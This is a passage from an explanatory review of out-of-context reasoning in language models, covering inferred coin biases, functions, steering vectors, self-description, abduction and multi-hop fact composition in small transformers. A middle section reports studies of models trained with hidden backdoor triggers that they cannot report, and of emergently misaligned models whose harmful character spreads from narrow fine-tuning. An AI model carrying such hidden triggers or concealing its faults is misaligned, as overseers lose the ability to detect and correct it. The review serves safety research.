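so the flips favour the biased coin by about 3,700 to 1. No single flip comes close to this. One head favours the biased coin by only 1.4 to 1, and one tail favours the fair coin by about 1.7 to 1.

Training measures the same thing in another form. The loss on each flip is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693 per flip, while one that predicts 70% heads has an average loss of 0.611. The saving of 0.082 is tiny, but over 100 flips it adds up to 8.23, and *e* to the power of 8.23 is again about 3,700. More generally, the total loss is

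−log *P*(*d*₁ | *z*) − log *P*(*d*₂ | *z*) − … − log *P*(*d*ₙ | *z*)

and the value of *z* that makes the documents most probable also makes this sum smallest. Each document pushes the weights slightly, and the pushes that agree accumulate, so the model can learn the bias without ever holding two flips in its prompt at once.

A lower loss does not guarantee that the model can describe what it has learned. The model could adjust its prediction after the coin's name without being able to report the bias. Training rewards it only for predicting flips, so the ability to bet sensibly on the coin or describe it has to come from something other than that reward.

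In the experiment, each model was trained on flips of four coins with meaningless names such as KLS. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% of the time for the other half. The training text contained 1,500 single flips per coin, written as small pieces of Python code, and training went through this text four times. GPT-3.5 could usually identify which side a coin favoured but not whether a coin was biased or fair. GPT-4 could do both.

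Telling 70% from 80% takes much more evidence. The researchers calculate that even an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to get this right 90% of the time and 200 flips to get it right 95% of the time. When asked to choose between the two numbers, every model preferred 80%, so a single model's answer was unreliable. But models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly, and by comparing models the researchers could tell which coin a model had learned in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

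The models had also learned the wrong probabilities. On average, they gave heads a probability of about 82% for a 70% coin and about 97% for an 80% coin. Minimising the loss can't explain this, because predicting 97% for an 80% coin gives an average loss of at least 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 from treating the coin as fair. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the models' earlier training on human feedback, which tends to push probabilities towards extremes, or something undisclosed in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The overshoot also makes the models' preference for 80% look less like a mistake, since 80% is close to the 82% they predict for the 70% coin.

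### Functions, mixtures and parity

For the functions task, the researchers gave 19 simple functions random six-letter names and trained GPT-3.5 on 96,000 short Python programs with their outputs. Most of these programs applied a function to a whole number between −99 and 98. The model could then write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, but functions that both multiply and add were harder. It could also find an input that would give a stated output, although the training text only went from input to output. The researchers think the reversal curse doesn't apply here because a model that has recognised a function as "add 14" already learned how to undo it in pretraining.

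A common function such as *x* + 14 might be easy because it appears so often in pretraining data. The researchers therefore ran a second version with constants up to about 1,000, and the model could still define functions such as *x* + 883. But the results were erratic. GPT-3.5 defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time and *x* + 5 almost never. For *x* + 5 it often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3, so it had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but not which one.

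Combining two inferred functions was harder still. The researchers trained the model on combinations of eight of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others. Its accuracy was 20 points above the baseline when it had to add or subtract two functions' outputs, but only six points above when it had to feed one function's output into another. As with the invented families, training on some combinations did little to improve accuracy on others.

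In most of these tasks, the hidden value has a name, and the model could learn what the name stands for. Real documents seldom name the thing they are evidence for, so the mixture task leaves the name out. Each training document applies one of two rules, chosen at random, to three numbers, and nothing indicates that there are two rules or what they are. After training, the researchers listed five rules and asked the model which ones the task used, counting an answer as correct only if it named exactly the right two. GPT-3.5 did poorly but better than the baseline, and it could also report how many rules there were. This is the closest of the five tasks to learning from ordinary text, though the test questions still opened with a prompt in the style of the training documents, which the researchers say helped.

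The parity task hides the values of eight variables, each 0 or 1. Each document states whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even. Such a statement about four different variables gives no information about any one of them, so the model has to combine documents, as in solving a set of equations. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, against 50% for guessing. The task is somewhat easier than it sounds because the researchers let a variable appear more than once in a sum, and two appearances cancel out. For example, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1. By a simple count, about 6% of the documents depend on only one variable in this way. The model can learn that variable's value from a single document, though it still has to work out that the pairs cancel.

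### The same evidence in the prompt, and larger models

GPT-3.5 probably had enough evidence when it failed with the same documents in its prompt. A hundred flips are plenty to distinguish a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time from a fair one. Going from 10 documents to 200 barely improved the answers in any task, and made them worse in the mixture task. On the locations task, the newer GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 when both had the documents in their prompts, but still worse than fine-tuned models.

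However, a model that can write out its reasoning could estimate a coin's bias by counting heads, and a reasoning model of late 2026 would probably find most of these hidden values easily from the prompt. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method works better in general.

GPT-4 gave better answers than GPT-3.5 in all four tasks that the researchers ran on both. In the locations task, it also predicted distances better, with an average error of about 180 km instead of 280 km. In the other three, the two models fitted the training text about equally well, so GPT-4's advantage was in stating and using what it had learned. This suggests that the ability grows with model size, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how the two models or their fine-tuning differ. Results for the open models were mixed. On the parity task, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights was better than the 70-billion-weight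 version at stating the variables' values directly, but worse at using them inside other code.

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought these abilities were still too simple and brittle to matter for safety, but expected them to improve with scale. Their fine-tuning text contained only evidence about the hidden values. Pretraining text is far more varied and includes many irrelevant documents, which could make a pattern harder to find. They add that the variety might also help a model generalise. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence that ordinary training can produce the ability than of how strong it is now.

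### One vector added to the model

One commenter on these results suggested that fine-tuning only links the function's random name to an idea the model already has. On this account, the model already has some internal representation of "subtract 176", because it can answer questions about that function when a prompt describes it. At first the name does not activate this idea more than any other, but each training step strengthens the link between the name and whichever idea best predicts the outputs. Once the link is strong, the model can define the function, invert it or use it in a program, because pretraining has already taught it to do these things with the idea. The commenter doubted that "reasoning" was the right word for this.

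Treutlein and colleagues largely accepted this but pointed out that the models learned to predict the training data far more reliably than to state the rule. One of them then compared, for each model and function, how well the model predicted outputs for new inputs and how often it wrote the correct definition. The correlation between the two was only about 0.16. If both abilities relied on a single idea, one would expect them to rise and fall together. Arithmetic mistakes could hide some of the connection, since a model may know the rule and still calculate badly.

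Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the link inside Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added component called an adapter. The adapter reads a hidden state and adds something to the layer's output, and in principle it could add something different for every token. They compared what it added for 20 tokens from a training example with what it added for 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about naval history. Nearly all 40 additions lay along the same line. The adapter had thus learned something close to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's states in one direction.

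They tested this in two ways. First, they averaged the adapter's additions into one vector and added it to the original model. In the functions task, the model could still describe the function, though less reliably. Second, they trained a vector from scratch, with no adapter, and it matched or outperformed the adapter on every task except one. In the locations and functions tasks, they added the vector only at the code name, such as "City 12345", and this was enough for the model to identify the real city or function and answer further questions about it.

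Like the commenter, they hypothesize that the model already represents the concept and that fine-tuning finds a direction that activates it. This would also explain why a model learns Istanbul more easily than Ankara, if pretraining gives it a stronger representation of the better-known city. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* found that models generalise better from facts that a simple formula can already read from their hidden states, which fits this hypothesis.

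Several results fit less neatly with the hypothesis that training simply finds the model's existing concept of London. If it did, the learned vector should resemble the difference between the model's state for "London" and its state for the code name. That difference does work as a steering vector in the early layers, but the learned vectors point in almost unrelated directions. Training the same function again from a different random start also gives quite a different vector. Many directions must lead to the same answers, and the hypothesis does not explain why. When the researchers translated the Tokyo vector into tokens with the logit lens, they got a meaningless list.

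Generalisation also depended heavily on which layers had adapters. An adapter on one well-chosen layer let the model generalise, but adapters on all layers gave almost no generalisation in the functions and locations tasks, perhaps because they had enough capacity to memorise the training text. The best layer was the second for one function and the fifteenth for Tokyo. So training sometimes fits the documents without teaching the model the general concept, and restricting the adapter may leave fewer ways for this to happen.

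Wang and colleagues tested only one model, and they did not test coins, mixtures or parity. Parity would be the most interesting of these to test, because the model has to combine documents before it can determine which value to attach to a name.

### Models that describe their own habits

The pattern behind the training data can also be a habit of the model itself. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to always choose the same kind of option, either risky or safe, in many invented situations. The training text never labelled either option as risky, but the model described its habit when asked about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which such a model describes its attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking". *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* reports that other models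 in the 2025 experiment learned to write code with security holes and could then describe their code as insecure. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on risky and safe choices with Gemma.

The model may be able to describe itself correctly without introspection, that is, without examining its own workings to answer. Wang and colleagues found that a single vector in layer 22 could make Gemma choose the safe options. Translated into tokens, the vector gave words such as "cautious", "lowering" and several words for "reduce" in other languages. A vector that pushes the model towards caution in every situation would make it choose the safe option, and also the word "cautious" when someone asks what it is like.

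*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same finding. It takes the success of a single vector as a sign that the self-reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. Its experiments added vectors representing concepts to models' internal states, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise suggests that noticing such an addition and reporting a trained habit may involve related mechanisms. But the self-reports would look the same if the vector only affected the model's choice of words.

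*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a harder test, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions by weighing several attributes of each option, with randomly chosen weights. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own decisions. A general push towards one concept, such as "cautious", can't encode a set of random numbers, so these reports need another explanation. The models might have learned each weight as a separate association, much as GPT-3.5 learned each coin's bias, or they might have some real access to how they decide.

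*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) supports the simpler account in at least one respect. Its experiments produced self-description with the smallest possible adapter, which can add only a single direction, and a single steering vector could reproduce the effect. The representations were specific to each subject, with no sign of a general faculty for self-knowledge. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the untrained ability unreliable and trains models to report what fine-tuning has taught them, which is no longer out-of-context reasoning.

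The self-reports fail in another of Betley and colleagues' tasks, in which a model learns to choose the risky option only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, and then has to report that it has such a backdoor. Wang and colleagues' versions of Gemma learned this behavior almost perfectly, even for new examples, but reported it less well than the original model, which had no backdoor. Surprisingly, one fixed vector was again enough to produce the behavior. The vector seems to change which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so that the last token picks up information from the trigger when there is one. A model can evidently learn a conditional rule this way without being able to describe it, so its failure to report a backdoor is weak evidence that it has none.

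Self-description has been most useful so far for broader changes in character. Fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, sometimes makes it harmful in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 first on data that causes this and then on data that reverses it. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than both the original model and the repaired ones did. They conclude that asking a model about itself can provide useful information about its safety. The shift in ratings in both directions supports this conclusion, but a model that has become harmful in general may call itself harmful for the same reason that it produces other harmful statements.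 Self-ratings may also be unreliable for a model that hides its faults.

### Working back from behaviour to its explanation

In the tasks so far, the model had to infer a rule from many examples. A model can also start from a rule it has learned and recognise an example of it, which is called abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Rain is a likely explanation for a wet lawn, but if the day is dry and there is a sprinkler nearby, the sprinkler is a better one.

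Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested this with three invented chatbots. Pangolin, from the earlier experiments, speaks German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of its replies. They then gave a fine-tuned model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one chatbot's habit, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves. Nothing in the prompt connected the habit to a name.

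After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl, the next most common name, less than 1% of the time. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl less often after examples full of words that begin with vowels than it did with no examples. It was better at describing each habit than at naming the chatbot, so the step that usually failed was naming, which depended on the fine-tuning text.

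The 84% result for Pangolin is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o already gave that name 49% of the time when it had seen no replies. The German replies raised the rate considerably, but the only chatbot the model identified was the one it already tended to name. The researchers suggest that the other names may be harder to produce because they consist of more tokens, but they acknowledge that this wouldn't explain why the model also described Pangolin's habit more often than the other chatbots' habits.

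In a second experiment, the examples came in training instead of in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o to talk like Axolotl, in seven rounds. The first round used replies in which 30% to 40% of the words began with a vowel, and the share rose by ten points each round. Only one copy had first read the descriptions of the chatbots. That copy reached an average of 50% after four rounds, while the other needed all seven. Reading about a habit also made it easier to learn in the earlier experiment, where a LLaMA model discovered the bonus for German replies only after it had read about Pangolin.

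Imran and colleagues wanted to know whether the model learned faster because it had inferred that it was supposed to be Axolotl. It called itself Axolotl more often after the first round, and most often after the second. The rate then mostly fell, and after the sixth round it was below where it had started, even as the model became better at the habit. The model may have forgotten the descriptions as it learned from new text. Or it may have learned faster without identifying the chatbot, only because the descriptions had made the habit more familiar.

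The researchers propose two ways a model might get from German replies to the name Pangolin. It might first infer the habit, "answers in German", and then look up which chatbot has it, a two-step process like the one for questions about singers and their mothers. Or fine-tuning might place the name and the descriptions close together in the model's internal space, so that anything that activates the description also makes the name more likely. Only the first would let a model answer questions that go beyond the association, such as which chatbot would *not* have written these replies, or whether the chatbot is named after an amphibian. The researchers did not ask such questions, and the results so far are compatible with either explanation.

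### When the explanation changes the model's character

If a model learns best from text that fits an idea it already has, then a narrow set of documents can teach it much more than they state. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then behaved in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century, which they called weird generalization. One explanation is that a few old bird names fit the idea of a nineteenth-century speaker better than they fit a special rule about birds, so training strengthened the whole idea.

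A model could infer a person's identity in the same way. Biographical details that are each harmless and true of many people may together fit only one person in history. A model trained on such details as facts about itself might also adopt that person's opinions, even though no document named the person. Someone who checked each document separately would find nothing wrong.

How far a trained persona spreads beyond its training setting may be partly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a fine-tuned model shows a persona in the setting it was trained on and how often it does so elsewhere. When both rates were converted to a scale based on the bell curve, where 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes 2, and plotted against each other, the points often fell on a straight line. Suppose the line has a slope of one half, and a persona that appears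 50% of the time in the training setting appears 16% of the time elsewhere. If more training raises the first rate to 98%, the second should rise to about 50%. A developer who knew the line could estimate how much a persona had spread from tests in the training setting alone.

When researchers fine-tuned only three consecutive layers, an unsafe persona spread more strongly if those layers were early in the model than if they were late. This fits the idea that fine-tuning links an input to a concept the model already has, because a concept activated early has more layers left in which to affect what the model does.

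## Small models trained from scratch: which facts can be combined

The models in the fine-tuning experiments had all been pretrained, so their ability to combine facts could have come from any of their pretraining text. To find out which text produces the ability, researchers train small networks from scratch on text they write themselves. This lets them test the networks on combinations of facts that are certain to be new.

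### A world with every fact on record

Most of these studies copy a design from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, in which Wang and colleagues generated a world of 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. Every entity has 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. The network reads each fact as three symbols, such as "Ann, boss, Ben" or "Ben, home town, Cork" in ordinary words. A combined example leaves out the bridge entity, here Ben, so the network has to complete "Ann, boss, home town" with "Cork".

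The training text contains all 40,000 single facts, but the researchers build combined examples from only a random 95% of them. These 38,000 are the exposed facts, and the other 2,000, which appear only on their own, are the isolated facts. Each of the two facts in a two-hop question can be exposed or isolated, so there are four kinds of question. The world contains 40,000 × 20 = 800,000 two-hop questions, and multiplying this total by the share for each of the two facts (95% if exposed, 5% if isolated) gives the approximate number of each kind.

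| First fact (Ann's boss) | Second fact (Ben's home town) | Share of questions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 722,000 |
| Isolated | Exposed | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 38,000 |
| Exposed | Isolated | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 38,000 |
| Isolated | Isolated | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 2,000 |

Only one question in 400 depends on two isolated facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses the same split and tests 3,000 new questions of every other kind but only 1,987 of this kind, presumably because its world contained no more. A network could fail all of them and lose only a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy on a random sample, so researchers have to score each kind separately.

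### Training long past memorisation

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, on the single facts and 273,600 combined examples, or 7.2 combined examples for every exposed fact. After about 14,000 training steps, the network completed more than 99% of its training text correctly. By then, it had never scored above 9.2% on new questions that combined two exposed facts.

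The researchers kept training the network after it had memorised its training text. Accuracy on the new questions rose to almost perfect, after about 50 times as many steps as memorisation had taken. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

The delay depended on the ratio of combined examples to single facts. With 18 combined examples per exposed fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished memorising. Increasing the amount of text by adding entities at the same ratio did not change the delay.

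A ratio of 18 conclusions in the training data per exposed fact is extreme. Each exposed fact leads to an entity with 20 facts of its own, about 19 of them exposed, so about 19 conclusions follow from it. At a ratio of 18, the training data contains about 95% of all the conclusions that follow from exposed facts, and at 7.2 it contains 38%. For most subjects, ordinary text probably states far less than 38% of them.

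Wang and colleagues explain both the delay and the effect of the ratio by how much each method must store. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising everything takes 313,600 items (40,000 single facts and 273,600 conclusions), while chaining takes at most 78,000, even with a second copy of the 38,000 exposed facts. The network learns to memorise more quickly, but memorising takes four times as much storage. At a ratio of 1, memorising would also take 78,000 items, so the network would gain little by switching to chaining.

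The pressure to change comes largely from weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. When the researchers strengthened the weight decay, the network learned to combine facts sooner, as their explanation predicts. The explanation also accounts for the result with more entities, because doubling the number of entities doubles the number of facts each method must store, so the ratio stays the same. The number of facts only roughly tracks the weight penalty, but that is exact enough for these predictions.

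### Where the two lookups happen

Wang and colleagues applied activation patching and the logit lens to the network at several stages of its long training to see what changed. In the finished network, by layer 5, the hidden state at "boss" encodes Ben, and the state at "home town" still encodes only the relation. The layers above combine the two to produce Cork.

The network could already identify Ben when it had only just memorised its training text. At that stage, replacing the state that held Ben hardly changed the answer, so the network was probably recalling "Ann, boss, home town, Cork" as one memorised string. That state gained influence on the answer over the following training steps. The lookup in the upper layers took much longer to form. Yang and colleagues found something similar in Llama 2, which was often better at retrieving a bridge than at using it.

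With isolated facts, the hidden state at layer 5 still held the correct bridge entity. According to Wang and colleagues, the upper layers lacked a copy of the second fact. An isolated fact never appears at the end of a chain in training, so storing it there never helps the network.

A second task, comparing two people by an attribute such as age, supports this explanation. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can do both at once in its lower layers and needs only one copy of each fact. After long training, it compared people correctly even when both ages were isolated facts. The network could therefore use isolated facts, and had trouble only when it had to look one up late. Greenblatt's results with commercial models fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 could add two numbers it had recalled, but could almost never name the element whose atomic number was the sum.

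In a harder version, the researchers withheld some people's ages and gave only a small random share of the comparisons between those people and others whose ages were known. The network then had to compare the ages of two people whose ages were both withheld. It was right 99.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing, and it had worked out most of the missing ages, although no sentence stated them and it was never trained to give them. This is inductive out-of-context reasoning, much like the identification of City 50337. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, did little better than guessing when given the facts in their prompts, but a reasoning model of late 2026 might well succeed by searching through the comparisons.

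### The second fact needs the exposure

Wang and colleagues tested chains of two exposed facts and chains of two isolated ones, so their results can't show which of the two isolated facts caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested all four combinations of exposed and isolated facts in a world of the same size. Their network first memorised its training text, then learned to answer new questions that combined two exposed facts, and much later learned to answer questions that went from an isolated fact to an exposed one. It never learned to answer questions that ended with an isolated fact, whether the first fact was exposed or isolated. Some of the training runs lasted three weeks.

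Ye and colleagues then changed the training data so that certain exposed facts never ended a combined example. The data still included those facts on their own and at the start of chains. The network failed on questions that needed one of them as the second step and did as well as before on the rest. So for the network to use "Ben, home town, Cork" as the second step in a new question about Ann, that fact must have ended a chain in training, though not necessarily one that started from Ann. The more chains a fact had ended in training, the sooner the network could use it as the second step in new questions.

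The network can use an isolated fact as the first step because of the word order. Its state at "boss" is the same whether it is reading "Ann, boss" or "Ann, boss, home town", so learning the single fact shapes the state that the two-hop question relies on.

The upper layers still have to recognise that state as Ben. Ye and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which shows how closely two hidden states point in the same direction. Many different facts lead to Ben, and early in training each one produced a different state. The states from exposed facts became more similar as the network learned to combine them. The states from isolated facts joined them later, as the network learned to start from an isolated fact. This happened when isolated facts made up 20% of the total, but not when they made up 50% or 70%. A network seems to need a large majority of exposed facts before it can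 align the states from isolated facts with the rest.

How easily the bridge could be decoded was a much weaker indicator of whether the network could combine facts. In the memorisation stage, the logit lens already found the right bridge for 92.1% of exposed facts, when the network could hardly answer any new question. Biran and colleagues saw the same problem in Llama 3, where the bridge was as readable when the model failed as when it succeeded.

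The network learned to answer new combined examples even when trained only on combined examples, though it took longer. In another run, Ye and colleagues removed some single facts but kept the combined examples that depended on them, and the network could state the missing facts when asked. It had inferred that Ann's boss was Ben from examples of where Ann's boss lives, works and so on. When they removed all the exposed single facts, however, this ability appeared early in training and then faded while accuracy on two-hop questions kept rising, so by the end the network was using facts it could no longer state.

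These patterns held with some changes of scale. In chains of three facts, only the first could be isolated. A larger network, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, went through the same three stages, but its accuracy on questions that began with an isolated fact fluctuated.

The pattern also fits the results of Balesni and colleagues, whose models could use Scala, but not Hay, as a bridge. The facts about Scala had very probably appeared at the end of many chains in the pretraining data.

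### What the upper layers learn from an isolated fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats the experiment over 3.5 million training steps and finds the same division. The network answered every new question that combined two exposed facts, over 80% of those where the first fact was isolated and the second exposed, and almost none where the second fact was isolated. The paper then examines why training on a fact thousands of times on its own teaches the upper layers nothing useful about it.

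The proposed explanation is that the upper layers never learn to look up isolated facts, because the lower layers already do this during training. When the network processes "Ben, home town" as a single fact, the state at "home town" already represents Cork by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that state into the output "Cork". In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Ben and "home town" as separate states and have to look up Cork themselves.

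The researchers tested this in two ways. They first checked how well a linear formula could predict the network's last hidden state from its state at layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts, as it should be if the upper layers only pass on a finished answer, but much worse for two-hop questions. This is modest evidence on its own, because a good linear fit doesn't prove that the upper layers do nothing else.

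The other test is more convincing because it intervenes in the computation. The researchers stopped the last token from drawing information from earlier tokens, in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, cutting the link from "home town" back to "Ben" in the lower layers badly reduced accuracy, while cutting it in layers 6 to 8 had only a minor effect. For two-hop questions, cutting the link from "home town" back to "boss" in the lower layers made almost no difference, while cutting it in layers 6 to 8 brought accuracy close to zero.

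They also trained the upper layers directly on the isolated facts, supplied as internal states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, which is hard to explain unless the upper layers had been missing those facts. This completes the account that Wang and colleagues began, in which the upper layers don't hold isolated facts because the network never has to retrieve them there when it reads them.

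### A hundred thousand invented biographies

Karmim and colleagues tested whether a network does better at this task when the facts are in English instead of arbitrary symbols and each fact appears in several wordings. They used biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer, a city of work, one friend and one enemy. The network reads five versions of every biography, with different wording and the details in a different order.

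The researchers split the people into two halves, with each person's friends and enemies in the same half. They added combined text about only one half, so nobody in the other half appeared in a combined sentence. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the network on questions about three quarters of the people in the half with combined text, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the other half.

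When pretraining included no combined text, the network recalled 97% of the single facts about the people in the test but answered about 1% of the two-hop questions, which is chance level. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised the two-hop score to 8% for the exposed half and did not raise it for the other half. Networks of 124, 354 and 774 million weights gave the same result. Giving the facts in five wordings therefore made them easy to recall but no easier to combine.

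They then tried nine kinds of added pretraining text. Sentences that named the friend, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", did not raise accuracy on their own. Sentences that left the name out ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") raised accuracy to 54% on the test quarter of the exposed half. When the name is in the sentence, the network can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane", so it isn't trained to predict the town without her name. The best mixture, which combined both kinds of sentence with the same facts in a database format, reached 76%.

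On the unexposed half, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% whatever text the researchers added. They ran these tests on the smallest network and on a Llama-style network of the same size, which did no better. The runs without added text suggest that a moderately larger network wouldn't help, but even the largest network in those runs was much smaller than a commercial model.

The 76% probably overstates how much the network inferred. Karmim and colleagues say they kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they don't say they kept the matching sentences out of pretraining. If the pretraining text stated that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, the network could answer from memory. Their results suggest this happened. On questions for which the network had learned both single facts, it answered only 60% correctly with the best mixture. A network that combined the facts should score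 higher on those questions than it does overall. The researchers conclude that the added text taught associations about particular people and no reusable way to combine facts.

The results on three-hop questions fit this conclusion. Accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% for questions about everyone, including people about whom the network had read many two-hop sentences.

### How much practice longer chains need

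Training on longer chains works, but it takes far more examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. They arranged 500 people in five groups of 100 and gave everyone 20 relations to people in the next group, so every chain of up to four steps has a definite answer. Every question starts from someone in the first group, and each additional step multiplies the number of possible questions by 20.

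The researchers used half of all the two-hop questions as their baseline amount of training and increased it until the network could answer more than 80% of new questions. They tried only certain multiples of that baseline, so the threshold is approximate.

| | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Training questions that sufficed | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
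| Share of possible questions | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Accuracy jumped from 4.9% with 100,000 three-step training questions to 94.6% with 200,000. In a smaller world with ten relations per person, the network needed five times the basic amount for three steps and 20 times for four. With each added step, the network had to read a smaller share of the possible questions, so it was learning something more general than the individual answers, but the number it had to read still grew very fast.

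A longer chain has more facts to look up and many more possible sequences of relations. Yao and colleagues separated these two difficulties by keeping the chain at four steps but allowing only one relation at each of the first two. The basic amount of training was then enough, even though the network still had to combine four facts. When they allowed more relations at those steps, the amount needed rose quickly. Most of the extra training is therefore needed because of the variety of possible chains. With 20 relations, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 possible four-step chains for each starting person.

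These thresholds partly reflect how long the training lasted. Yao and colleagues stopped after 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for the longest chains, while Wang and colleagues saw their network keep improving for hundreds of thousands. A network trained for longer might need fewer questions, but it would still need more layers for longer chains. Yao and colleagues found that the network looks up the facts one after another in successive layers, and they give a theoretical argument that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the length of the chain.

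### Why writing the step down helps

A chain of thought removes most of these requirements. In the layer-based account, this is because a written bridge re-enters the network at the first layer. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives a complementary explanation based on how facts are spread across the training text.

Documents tend to discuss related things together, and if two things often occur in the same document, a model can learn directly how one predicts the other. Many documents mention France and Paris together, and others mention Paris and its oceanic climate. Suppose that few describe the climate of France's capital without naming Paris. A model asked about the climate of the French capital then has little direct evidence, but it has plenty linking France to Paris and Paris to its climate. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" before answering lets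 it use both links.

In symbols, if *a* is the subject of the question, *b* a possible bridge and *c* the answer, and if *a* tells us nothing more about *c* once we know *b*, then

*P*(*c* | *a*) = Σ_*b* *P*(*b* | *a*) × *P*(*c* | *b*)

where the sum runs over all the possible bridges. Text in local clusters supplies good estimates of the two probabilities on the right and a poor estimate of the one on the left. A model that writes down the most likely *b* and then predicts *c* from it is approximating the sum. Swanson did the same with his two sets of papers, which were clusters that shared blood viscosity and little else.

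This explains why the intermediate step helps, but a network could in principle take it without writing it out. The experiments with isolated facts suggest why it often can't, since the text that teaches *P*(*c* | *b*) presents *b* as a word in the input.

### Why large models need not behave the same way

Large models can probably use some facts as a second step even if their training text never used those facts that way, although a literal reading of these results would rule this out. Ye and colleagues offer their findings as "preliminary guidance" for large models, whose knowledge is far richer and more connected than 40,000 random facts. They defend their proportions of combined and bare facts by arguing that real text probably contains more combined facts than bare ones and mentions only a minority of things in isolation. This sounds right for well-known subjects like Paris, but much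 less so for obscure ones like the mother of a minor politician.

Exposed and isolated facts are also much less clearly separated in real text. When an article mentions the currency of someone's country without naming the country, a model has to look up a fact about a country it has identified but not read. The upper layers of the small networks lacked this practice. This supports the earlier guess about why models in the SOCRATES test did so much better on countries than on years. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that merely occur near each other in long documents could provide the same practice.

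The strongest evidence against a literal reading comes from the fine-tuning experiments of Feng and colleagues. They asked about the mayor of the city with the Sensoji temple, and the last fact needed to answer is, in the terms used here, an isolated one. The small networks failed on all but a few such questions, but OLMo ranked the right answer near the top. It used new facts only a little less reliably as the second step than as the first.

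Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference between OLMo and the small networks. Wang and colleagues found that larger networks learned in fewer steps but succeeded and failed on the same kinds of question as smaller ones, and Karmim and colleagues saw no improvement across a sixfold range of sizes. Both studies used artificial text at every size. OLMo is larger and was also trained on more varied text, and the variety seems the likelier cause.

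GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to reconcile with these studies. Yao and colleagues' calculations imply that a network should need enormous numbers of practice questions to answer a five-step question without writing down any intermediate steps. Astra's training text is unlikely to have contained enough chains like the one from Ulm to a chemical element, yet Astra answered the Ulm question correctly 62% of the time. Either practice with short chains carries over to longer ones when a model is trained on varied text, though it did not for the invented biographies, or Astra's design lets it use a fact as a later step without storing a separate copy in its upper layers.

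## Changes to architecture and training text that reduce the limit

The small networks' failure on questions that ended with an isolated fact has two likely explanations. The network may store the fact at the wrong depth, in which case running the lower layers again should help. Or it may retrieve the fact only in response to the word "Ben" and not when Ben is an internal state, in which case it should help to turn that state back into something like the word. Researchers have tried both remedies, and others have kept the ordinary network and changed its training text.

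### Running the same layers again

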